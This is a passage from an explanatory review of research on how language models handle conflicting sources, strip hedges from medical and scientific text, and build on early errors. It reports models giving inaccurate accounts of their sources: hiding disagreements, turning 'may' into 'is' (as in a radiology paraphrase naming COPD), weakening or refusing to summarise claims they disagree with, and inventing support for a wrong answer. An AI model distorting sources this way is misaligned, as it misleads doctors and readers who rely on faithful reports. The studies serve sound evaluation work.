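Models also have difficulty telling kinds of conflict apart. In the same study, from October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the experts' category for 70.0% of 406 questions. Removing all the publication dates lowered this share by only 0.7 percentage points, so the model probably recognises outdated pages from their content. Khatri and colleagues also took 96 questions on which the sources agreed and rewrote one result for each to give a wrong answer. The model classified 28% of the altered sets as free of conflict and found some kind of conflict in 25% of the unaltered ones.

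### Two names for one singer

In an April 2026 experiment, reported in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı gave models two conflicting answers to a question that seemed to have only one. They collected news articles in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and added a sentence to two of them. In one example, one article named John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of an invented band called Cinderfax, and the other named John Ashwren. The researchers then asked a model for the vocalist's name. Other questions concerned the editor of a newspaper, the chief executive of a company and the chairman of an organisation.

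When the two articles were in different languages and totaled about 1,000 words, twelve models gave only one of the two names in 98.8% of 28,800 runs and both names in only 85 runs. GPT-5.2, the most capable model in the study, gave a single name every time. With about 25,000 words of text, the models gave both names in 27 runs and found neither in 15% of runs.

However, each question ended with the instruction "Answer with only the full name", which leaves little room for a second name. When Östling and Kurfalı removed it, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 runs with short texts (37%), up from 2 of 3,000. The much smaller GPT-5 nano gave both in 12% of runs with short texts and 0.4% with long ones. The researchers conclude that most conflicts still go unreported, which was true in these runs. But GPT-5.2's original score reflected the requested format more than its ability to notice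 conflicts. The researchers did not publish the same control for GPT-5.2 with long texts, and they ran the reasoning models at their lowest setting, so the models might report more conflicts at a higher one.

A bare name isn't a connected account, so the control shows the effect of asking for a short answer rather than a coherent one. Some of the other questions are also less clear-cut. A newspaper can have two editors and a company can change its chief executive, so a good answer would mention both names.

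Models miss conflicts in open-ended answers too. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built tasks from questions people had asked companies' search systems. In 309 of the tasks, the documents contradicted each other. Of the 13 models tested, GPT-4.1 recognised the contradiction least often, in 18.5% of its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 44.3%. More than a third of these tasks included explicit instructions about conflicts, and the rates would probably have been lower without them.

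### How ConflictScore works

FActScore cannot show that one document contradicts a claim if another supports it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a measure that keeps the documents separate. A model splits a text into atomic claims, then labels whether each document supports each claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it.

Let Dᵢ⁺ be the set of documents that support claim i, Dᵢ⁻ the set that contradict it, and n the number of claims. The count version, CS-C, is the share of claims that have at least one document on each side:

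CS-C = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[|Dᵢ⁺| > 0 and |Dᵢ⁻| > 0]

The ratio version, CS-R, averages the share of relevant documents that contradict each claim:

CS-R = (1/n) Σᵢ |Dᵢ⁻| / (|Dᵢ⁺| + |Dᵢ⁻|)

Lower scores are meant to be better. CS-R also needs a rule for claims with no relevant documents, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

Suppose that a model reads four documents about a footbridge and writes this invented report:

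> The footbridge opened in 1931 and closed after the 2019 flood cracked its foundations. Repairs will cost £2 million and take two years. Most residents want to keep the bridge.

The table shows the labels for its six claims, with a dash for an irrelevant document.

| Claim | Council report | Newspaper | Engineer's letter | Residents' newsletter | Contested | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
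| Opened in 1931 | Supports | Supports | – | Supports | No | 0 |
| Closed after the 2019 flood | Supports | Supports | Supports | – | No | 0 |
| The flood cracked the foundations | Supports | Supports | Contradicts | Supports | Yes | 1/4 |
| Repairs will cost £2 million | Supports | Contradicts | Contradicts | – | Yes | 2/3 |
| Repairs will take two years | Supports | – | Contradicts | – | Yes | 1/2 |
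| Most residents want to keep it | Contradicts | Supports | – | Supports | Yes | 1/3 |

Four of the six claims are contested, so CS-C is 4/6, or 0.67. The ratios add up to 1.75, so CS-R is 1.75/6, or 0.29. FActScore would be 100%, because at least one document supports every claim.

To check the labels, Liu and colleagues used 2,293 claims from existing collections that already recorded whether the documents conflicted. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method labelled 93.5% of the claims correctly, including 90.1% of those with a conflict and 97.7% of those without one. Many of the claims without a conflict were easy because the researchers had paired one supporting document with two random documents on other subjects. On contentious questions with real web pages, the method correctly labelled 83.5% of the 79 claims without a conflict, and only 70.9% with Claude Haiku 4.5. This sample is small,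 but its documents are more like those behind an ordinary report.

The team then asked three models to write reports of up to three paragraphs on 100 contentious subjects, using web pages that disagreed. The prompt did not mention the disagreement.

| Model | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.146 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.171 |

About half the claims in these reports were contested, and asking the models to hedge hardly changed the scores. Dividing CS-R by CS-C suggests that no more than about 30% of the relevant pages opposed a typical contested claim. The models therefore seem to have mostly written what the majority of their sources supported.

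### What a low score can hide

These results don't show that half the claims concealed a dispute, because ConflictScore doesn't measure concealment. If the model deleted the four contested claims from the footbridge report, only the opening and the closure would remain. Both scores would fall to zero, even though the reader would no longer learn that anyone disagrees. Adding six undisputed facts about the bridge would also lower CS-C, from 0.67 to 0.33, without any change to the disputed passages.

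An outright error can also improve the count. If the report gave the repair cost as £9 million, which all three relevant documents contradict, the claim would have no support and would no longer count as contested, so CS-C would fall to 0.50. CS-R would rise to 0.35 because of the error, which is a good reason to report both versions.

An honest report of the dispute could score better or worse than the one-sided original, depending on how the checker splits it into claims. Suppose the model writes that the council expects repairs to cost £2 million but the newspaper and the engineer expect £4 million. Liu and colleagues instruct the labeller to count a document as supporting a claim if it supports any part of that claim. If the sentence stays whole, all three documents therefore support it and CS-C falls to 0.50. If the checker splits it into two claims, one for each cost, both are contested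 and CS-C rises slightly, to 0.71. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest it may explain why detailed instructions to attribute statements did not reliably lower the scores.

Counting partial support rewards sentences that describe both sides of a dispute, as the team intended, but it can also hide the dispute when a sentence describes only one side. For example, the newspaper supports part of the claim "The bridge, which opened in 1931, will cost £2 million to repair", so a labeller following the rule could mark the newspaper as supporting the whole claim, including the cost. Requiring full support made almost no difference to accuracy on a sample of 100 claims. But that sample came from the collection used to check the labels, where most claims assert a single thing, so it barely tests the rule on compound sentences, where the rule matters.

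A better measure would start from the documents. A checker could list the points on which they disagree, decide which ones matter to the question, and see whether the report mentions each one. Leaving out the repair cost would then lower the report's score.

### Choosing the better source

When one of two conflicting sources is plainly unreliable, a model should choose the other. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models do this. They generated documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of different websites. In one pair, an encyclopedia entry gives an institute's budget as $11 billion, while a piece of fan fiction gives it as $9.5 billion. They instructed the model to ignore untrustworthy sources and counted an answer that gave both figures as wrong.

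The researchers also gave the model only the bad source, in which case it should have declined to answer. In a third task, the model had to summarise a good document and a bad one that contained different facts. The table averages the error rates over three kinds of bad source: posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction, and unattributed documents.

| Model | The bad source contradicts a good one | The bad source is the only one | The summary uses the bad source |
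|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 99.5% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.9% | 51.8% | 10.0% |
| o4-mini | 3.5% | 97.4% | 31.2% |
| o3 | 6.1% | 99.7% | 47.9% |

All four models, which date from 2025 or earlier, did far better than chance when the sources contradicted each other. o3 usually rejected a figure from fan fiction if an encyclopedia gave a different one, but almost always repeated the figure if nothing contradicted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning for one summary that a fan-fiction story was not a factual source, but the summary still mentioned a grant programme that appeared only in that story.

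Few real conflicts come with such obvious labels, and without them, features unrelated to quality can decide the answer. In the multilingual experiment, Östling and Kurfalı swapped the languages of the two articles while keeping the names in the same places. In 120 such comparisons between English and Russian, using the longest texts, GPT-5 mini chose the English article's name in both versions 93 times and the Russian article's name in both versions 4 times. The researchers estimate that factors other than language decided at least 90% of choices, but they appear to have divided the count for one language pair by the total for all ten pairs.

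The order of the documents can also matter. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) matched 81 health questions with 920 pairs of web documents, one answering yes and the other no, and used scientific evidence to determine the correct answer. GPT-4o was right 97.5% of the time when given only the correct document and 64.5% when given only the incorrect one. When given both, it was right 94.5% of the time if the correct document came first and 81.1% if it came second. A model that chose between the documents purely on quality would give the same answer in either order, so at least 13% of GPT-4o's answers depended on the order.

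Even the higher figure doesn't prove that the model weighed the sources well. GPT-4o answered 77.5% correctly with no documents at all, so it may sometimes have chosen the document that matched the answer it would have given without them. The correct answer was "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a model that always answered "no" would have come within eight points of GPT-4o's score in the less favourable order.

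Zhang and colleagues accepted only "yes" or "no", so a model could not report that the documents disagreed or qualify its answer. That format can overstate the evidence even for the correct answer. For the question "Can coffee help you lose weight?", the collection gives "yes" as the fact, but the analysis it relies on concluded only that caffeine "might promote" weight loss.

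## Turning "may" into "is"

A radiology report described extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition, as one of several possible explanations. When Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence, it gave COPD as the explanation. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, warn that a doctor who relied on the paraphrase could start treating COPD too soon. The model made this change even though it had no conflicting sources to reconcile and had not been asked for a short answer.

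### Measuring a change in certainty

Let c(x) be how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1. If x₀ is the source and x₁ is the model's version, the certainty difference is

δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀)

A positive δ means that the new version sounds surer. The distortion rate (CD) is the share of N rewrites in which certainty changes at all:

CD = (1/N) Σ 1[δ ≠ 0]

If three of ten rewrites sound more certain than their sources and two sound less certain, CD is 50%, and the model raised certainty 1.5 times as often as it lowered it.

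Nobody can observe c directly. Programs that score one text at a time gave many ordinary findings nearly the top score, so adding "strongly" or "definitely" hardly changed the result. Belem and colleagues therefore had a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two versions side by side. The judge saw them as Text A and Text B, without knowing which was the original, and chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It then compared them again in reverse order. If the two verdicts favored different versions, the researchers recorded no change.

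To check the judge, they asked 129 people to compare 240 pairs of scientific sentences on the same scale. The people agreed only weakly with one another, with an agreement score of about 0.25 out of 1. The judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one reader, but readers often disagree about whether a rewrite sounds more certain. The check covered only scientific sentences, so it does not show how well the judge handles radiology.

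The judge sometimes reports a change in certainty where there may be none. In an early trial with a similar prompt, it compared 100 pairs that other models had written to sound equally certain. It marked the new version as more certain in nine pairs and less certain in four.

### How often models changed the certainty

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which they had selected because they sounded uncertain. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the findings in the role of a New York Times journalist and simplified the X-ray sentences. The table shows the distortion rate for each task, followed by how many times each model raised certainty for every time it lowered it.

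| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-rays, paraphrased | X-rays, simplified | Raised per lowered, findings | Raised per lowered, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
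| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, both for scientific findings and for X-rays. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on scientific findings but raised certainty much more often than it lowered it on X-rays. Llama was balanced on findings but lowered certainty more often than it raised it on X-rays.

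Most of the changes were small. Counting only the changes that the judge called clear lowers the rate for news rewriting to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

Belem and colleagues suggest that models distort scientific findings more than X-ray sentences because their training data included similar scientific claims, whereas they have no prior information about an individual patient. But the prompts also differed. The one for paraphrasing findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, which could have led the models to replace "may" with something else. The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such instruction, and the one for simplifying them included an instruction to preserve all clinical information.

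Larger models still changed certainty often. When rewriting news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in 55.7% of sentences, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 69.5% and the full GPT-5.4 in 46.1%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15.1% of its news sentences, so it must have lowered it in about 31%. When it paraphrased X-ray sentences, it raised certainty in 16.2% and lowered it in under 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite: it raised certainty more often than it lowered it in news, and lowered it more often in X-ray paraphrases. These results suggest that the direction depends on both the model and the task, although the paper describes a general bias towards inflating certainty.

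Du, Lu and Qu (*Possible or Definite?*, 2026) found a much more one-sided pattern in medical text without using a model judge. A rule-based program searched 1,200 clinical documents for conditions and the phrases that qualify them, such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia", and found 9,184 pairs. Three models then summarised the documents for clinicians and rewrote them for patients. Of the conditions a model still mentioned, 34% to 46% kept their original level of certainty. Between 38% and 45% lost the qualifying phrase and became definite, and only 1% to 2% became more tentative.

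These figures may overstate the problem. A program that relies on a list of phrases could miss a hedge in everyday language, such as "we can't tell yet", and count the condition as definite. About a third of the pairs were also firm denials such as "no pneumonia", which contain no doubt for a model to remove. Still, failing to understand hedges is unlikely to be the main reason Gemini 2.5 Flash lost so many of them. When Du and colleagues asked it directly about 500 of the pairs, one at a time, it chose the correct level of certainty out of five for 78.4%.

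### Five rounds of paraphrase

To see whether the changes build up, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own previous output for up to five rounds and compared every version with the original sentence. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

The share of X-ray sentences with raised certainty kept growing after the first round, by 13 to 20 percentage points across the models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. The share with lowered certainty stayed almost flat, and was below 15% for every model except Llama.

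One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning fluid around the lungs. In a later version the effusions "may be present", and eventually they "are present". Each step is small, but once the hedge is gone, a model that receives only the latest version has no evidence that the radiologist was unsure and could restore the hedge only by chance. The judge's verdicts fit this account, since X-ray sentences that had become more certain than the original rarely changed back.

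The X-ray sentences also had more hedges to lose, with 4.84 uncertain expressions per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. Some of this difference exists because uncertain sentences were selected for the experiment, so ordinary radiology reports might change less over five rounds.

### Testing possible causes

Models usually choose each word partly at random, favoring more probable words, so some hedges could disappear by chance. Belem and colleagues tested this with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. Distortion rose by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, whereas it should have fallen if chance were the cause. Most of the additional changes made the text more certain.

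A likely reason is that greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, even when its lead is small. If a model gives "is" a 60% chance and "may be" 40%, random sampling keeps the hedge in about two of every five rewrites, while greedy decoding never keeps it. Greedy decoding would always keep the hedge where "may be" was more likely, so the overall increase suggests that the most probable wording was often the more assertive one. Measuring the probabilities of hedged and unhedged wordings would test this explanation directly, but Belem and colleagues did not do so.

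Less randomness does reduce some other errors. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* that repeated generation distorted information more when they increased the randomness. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that removing the randomness reduced by 76% the odds that a summary applied results more widely than the original text did. Someone who turns randomness down to protect the facts could therefore lose more of the hedges.

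Length explains part of the distortion, because removing "the evidence suggests that" makes a sentence both shorter and firmer. But several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of news rewrites that differed from their source by no more than one word.

Floor and ceiling effects are harder to rule out. A very tentative sentence can hardly become more tentative, or a very firm one firmer. To test whether this alone produced the imbalance, Belem and colleagues compared the most tentative quarter of the findings with the firmest quarter. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the tentative findings but lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the firm ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also made about a fifth of the firm findings firmer.

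The researchers argue that floor and ceiling effects cannot explain the whole difference because the two groups are the same size. But a tentative sentence has much further to rise than a firm one has to fall, so floor effects could still explain some of the imbalance. The researchers scored each source's certainty on a scale where ratios represent distance. In the examples they published, the firm X-ray sentences score only about 5 to 8 times as high as a typical middle one, which scores over 200 times as high as any tentative one. Floor effects cannot explain why two models strengthened findings that were already firm.

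A model might also write more confidently about claims it already accepts. Belem and colleagues asked the models how strongly they supported or opposed each scientific finding, then compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, so models did not state findings more firmly when they agreed with them. This counts against belief as the main cause but does not rule out a smaller effect. Models may have only weak opinions about most new findings, and noise in the judge's verdicts would also hide a modest effect.

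A model's firm beliefs affect how it summarises sources that contradict them. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were alike except that one made a claim the models agreed with and the other made a conflicting claim. Models reported the conflicting claims faithfully less often, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some weakened "confirmed" to "claims", while others reversed the claim or refused to summarise it. On subjective questions, where models had no firm belief, every model's summaries were faithful at least 86.6% of the time. Strong disagreement can therefore make a model express more doubt than its source, but this doesn't explain why models drop hedges from claims they have no reason to dispute.

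Belem and colleagues also suggest that training on people's preference for assertive answers may play a part, though they did not test it.

### Comparison with science journalists

Journalists change the certainty of findings too, so models asked to write news may be following the conventions of the genre. The collection the scientific findings came from also contains sentences from real news articles about them. Using the same judge, Belem and colleagues found that certainty had changed in 23.9% of these sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news sentences.

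The researchers describe this as a rough check, not a controlled comparison, because the journalists had more context and different aims. The selection of sentences also favoured the journalists. They kept only findings for which human raters had scored the news version as a close match in content, which probably excluded some of the journalists' worst distortions. The models' sentences were not filtered this way.

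The human rate also depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used closely matched pairs from the same collection but had people rate the certainty of each text separately on a four-point scale. Certainty changed in 60% of the pairs, which included tweets as well as news, and rose in 33% of the news pairs. The raters often disagreed, so some of these changes are probably noise, but the gap between 23.9% and 60% is too large to support any precise claim about how much worse models are.

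Journalists may not usually make findings sound more certain. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, found that news descriptions sounded slightly less certain overall than the abstracts reporting the same findings. A model that always turns "provide evidence" into "scientists have discovered" may be imitating a stereotype of science journalism more than what journalists usually do.

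Peters and Chin-Yee made a better-matched comparison, though they measured how widely a claim applies rather than how certain it sounds. They compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for other doctors. Summaries by the models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. For example, a model might turn a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. Many of these claims kept words such as "may" or "suggests", so a checker that looks only for missing hedges would overlook them.

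### A more settled account or a change of register?

A rise in certainty doesn't always make an account more coherent. One finding, which began "We show that this single meal", reported that the meal had a lasting impact. Gemini changed the opening to "Our findings demonstrate". Belem and colleagues list the sentence as an example of inflated certainty, although most readers would probably take the two versions as equally certain and Gemini's as slightly more formal.

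The change matters more when a source says that the happiness of having a child "may be strongest" at the first birth and the model writes that it "is strongest", because this presents an open question as answered. Reporting possible fluid around the lungs as definite does the same, but neither change connects one fact to another.

The COPD paraphrase goes further, because the hedge applied to a cause. The paraphrase omits both the hedge and the other possible diagnoses, leaving a single explanation for what the X-ray showed. The petrol in the warehouse file is similar, because a definite finding of petrol supports the story that somebody set the fire. These lost hedges are the clearest examples of narrative smoothing, but the published distortion rates do not separate them from changes of tone.

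Models also change register and certainty together when they edit existing text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models edit student essays written before ChatGPT existed. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, removed "perhaps" and reversed the reason the student had given. When models made general revisions, they used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and wrote more impersonally.

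But Abdulhai and colleagues did not count hedges, and another of their results suggests less certainty in essays written with a model. People who relied heavily on a model to write about whether money leads to happiness took a neutral position 68.9% more often than those who wrote without one. These users chose to rely on the model, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. Still, a formal style can make individual claims sound firmer even when the essay as a whole is more neutral.

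The evidence that a demand for coherence causes models to drop hedges is weak. Raised certainty meets the first condition for a coherence-driven error, because it makes a claim sound more settled than the evidence allows. But models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64.0% of scientific findings even when they paraphrased single sentences, which did not have to fit into a longer account. Rewriting findings as news raised the rates, but it changed the audience and style as well as the demand for a story.

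Whole documents offer slightly better support. When the five models paraphrased 500 academic abstracts or summarised their main findings, they changed the certainty of only 15% to 25% of the claims, but they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. This imbalance was much stronger than with single sentences, which would make sense if fitting claims together encouraged models to treat them as settled. But the summaries had to be one sentence long, which left little room for hedges. Belem and colleagues also have not yet validated the judge on whole documents.

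## Does training on likely text favour tidy accounts?

The firmer wording that greedy decoding tends to pick is probable because of how the model was trained. Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce a quantity called the next-token loss:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens in the training text, and p is the probability the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to what the author wrote. The formula has no term for truth or coherence, so each affects the loss only as far as it helps to predict the text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe the best possible result of pretraining as a model whose probabilities exactly match those of its training text.

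### Two dates for a school closure

Suppose that a historian's notes give two dates for the closure of a village school, 1962 and 1964. The training text contains many accounts written from notes like these. In 90% of them the author gives one date and ignores the other, and in 10% the author reports that the records disagree. If the model gives probability q to the settled version, its average loss on this choice is

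L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

| Probability of settling on one date | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.47 |
| 100% | Infinite |

If 90% of the training accounts settle a disagreement and the rest report it, the loss is lowest when the model settles it 90% of the time. A model that settles it more often incurs a large loss whenever an account reports the disagreement, so this training does not make a model tidier than its text. Greedy decoding can make it tidier because it always picks the most probable word. If the choice depends on a single word, the model will settle the disagreement every time.

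But greedy decoding chooses one word at a time, not a whole account. Suppose 90% of likely accounts were settled, but they were split evenly among 20 different first words, giving each word a probability of 4.5%. If the 10% that reported the disagreement all began with "Records", greedy decoding would choose that word and report the disagreement every time.

The 90% figure is invented. The example describes real models only if writers with conflicting sources usually settle on one version without mentioning the other, and if the training text includes the sources as well as the finished accounts. Nobody appears to have measured either condition. The closest evidence, on how science journalists treat hedges, is mixed.

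Even if writers usually settle on one version when sources conflict, they may have good reasons. A historian who finds sources giving both 1962 and 1964 for an event can phone the county archive, learn that 1962 is right, and leave out 1964. The published account need not mention the call, so a model trained on it learns to write like somebody who has checked. Training could therefore favour tidy accounts even if every account in the training text were true.

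Some errors can be explained without a preference for tidy accounts. A wrong birthday, for example, usually fits a biography no better than the right one. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining can produce errors even from error-free text, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

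### Training on right and wrong answers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether next-token training favours correct answers when wrong ones are equally common. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions his program could have generated. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

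When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave the correct solution 59.0%. When every error of a given type came from the same false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long. Larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, gave it about 55% to 57% with random errors and 49% to 51% with rule-based errors. Training therefore slightly favoured the truth over random errors, but usually not over errors that followed a rule. In one variant, where the false rule changed only the first multiplication, the correct solution got 55.6%.

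Krestnikov calls the rule-based errors coherent, meaning consistent across problems. That differs from narrative coherence, but the two may be related, because a sacked worker's revenge is a pattern that recurs across many stories. The experiment suggests that training would not filter out such a pattern merely because it was false in a particular case, but not that training would favour it over an equally common truth. Frequency mattered more. When wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones three to two, models preferred the wrong one in 72% of pairs.

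### Are false replies more like stories?

A 2024 study by Sui and colleagues offers indirect evidence, because false replies in its three dialogue datasets were more story-like than true ones. The table gives their classifier's average scores, and the last column shows the gap between false and true replies divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Collection | False | Partly false | True | Gap in standard deviations |
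|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 | 0.56 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 | 0.52 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | – | 0.638 | 0.11 |

The gap is large only in FaithDial, which is human-written, and in BEGIN, which mixes human replies with those of old models such as GPT-2. FaithDial's true replies also include generic and uncooperative ones, which leave little room for a story or an error. HaluEval's gap is small and reverses among the most story-like replies, where the top quarter of true replies starts at 0.768 and the top quarter of false ones at 0.759.

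Sui and colleagues also ran two regressions. The first predicted whether a reply was at least partly false from how story-like it was, and gave a coefficient of 0.631 (standard error 0.059). On this estimate, the chance that a reply is false rises from 59% at the bottom of the scale to 73% at the top. The effect is statistically clear, but the published fit implies a pseudo-R² of only about 0.002, so the score barely helps predict whether a particular reply is false. The association may be stronger within each collection. The regression appears to pool all three, since its number of replies matches their total, and HaluEval has the highest scores but the lowest share of false replies, which would weaken the overall trend.

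The second regression used how story-like a reply was to predict its coherence, as scored by a model trained to recognise conversations that researchers had deliberately made incoherent. The coefficient was 0.372, and predicted coherence rises from 0.61 for the least story-like reply to 0.69 for the most. The pseudo-R² is the 0.004 mentioned earlier. The regression does not include whether replies are true, so it cannot show that false replies are more coherent. Sui and colleagues also decline to claim that storytelling causes coherence.

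They nevertheless argue that confabulation has value. People use stories to make sense of incomplete information, to persuade one another and to recover from traumatic events. If models confabulate because they have learned to tell stories, removing the tendency might also remove a useful ability. This is a reasonable argument for preserving models' ability to tell stories, but a false account is more dangerous when it is persuasive. The researchers did not test whether users benefit from confabulated answers.

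In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) make a later, narrower proposal. They asked whether models could help with work like that of the scholar Saidiya Hartman, who uses openly speculative stories to write about enslaved people whom archives barely mention. They built timelines for 156 little-known people from a collection of Black writing, hid one event at a time and asked models to supply it. The best model, GPT-5-chat, with its best prompt, produced an event close enough in meaning to the hidden one 59.7% of the time. In a finished history, the other two fifths would be inventions. The team therefore proposes that models offer scholars several possibilities instead of asserting one, so that the gap in the record stays visible.

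### Defending an early mistake

A language model predicts each word from the text before it, including what it has already written, so an early mistake can make later mistakes more probable. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* by asking GPT-4 and the ChatGPT of the time 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 was not prime and explained that it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it correctly said no.

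ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims in this way and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Both models nearly always began their answers with "yes" or "no", before any reasoning. The researchers suggest that the explanation that followed then had to be consistent with that first word.

The false factorisation is close to a coherence-driven error, since it makes a wrong answer look supported and tends to disappear when the model has no answer to support. But the separate questions were also narrower and easier, and because the claims being checked were false, a model inclined to say no would have appeared to recognise them as false.

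Asking the models to think step by step removed all the errors about senators and left error rates of at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Reasoning models now do this by default, so the original results are mostly of historical interest. The risk for these models is an early mistake in their own working or in the text they are given.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over 100 turns and inserted wrong totals into the record of their earlier answers. Models that answered without reasoning, including larger ones, made more mistakes as the share of wrong totals rose. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed just as accurate even when every earlier total was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained them to complete the task instead of continuing the text. The software also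 removed their earlier reasoning between turns, which may have helped them start afresh.

Other reasoning models do worse. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave models hard competition problems and a wrong solution, and told them to check the solution first. Across four mathematics competitions, the wrong solution lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, by an average of about 33 percentage points, compared with about 3 for GPT-5 and 2 for Gemini 3 Pro. Open models still lost accuracy when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. In a number puzzle, their new attempts were also structured more like the wrong one. This looks more like copying a method than defending a conclusion.

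*PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models on science and coding questions, comparing the effects of adding a true or a false statement to the question. The false statements lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, 16.9 points. Its responses averaged only 45 tokens, so they contained very little working that could have exposed the error.

In both of these experiments, someone other than the model supplied the mistake. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Across 14 models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower in relative terms when the error appeared to be the model's own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference.

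Tsui also counted words that often signal a correction, such as "wait" and "hold on", in the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning, which normally uses the same next-token loss. The median answer contained none in the ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning traces. These counts measure how tidy this training text is. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the difference by 76%, which supports the idea that models rarely correct themselves partly because their training text contains few corrections.

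However, planted errors may be unusually easy to recognise. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes to them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models may therefore leave many mistakes uncorrected because they cannot recognise them in any setting.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, asked about single facts, as the 2023 study had, but found a much higher figure. They examined the reasoning of two small Qwen3 models on 2,500 problems. In nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination, the model got the same fact right when asked about it alone. The surrounding reasoning evidently led to the error, but that reasoning need not have contained an earlier mistake for the model to stay consistent with.

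*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) classifies 80% to 93% of four models' wrong answers to mathematical problems as cases in which the model built on an early error instead of correcting it. But the study counted only wrong answers, so these figures leave out cases in which a model noticed its mistake and recovered.

### Noticing that an event does not fit

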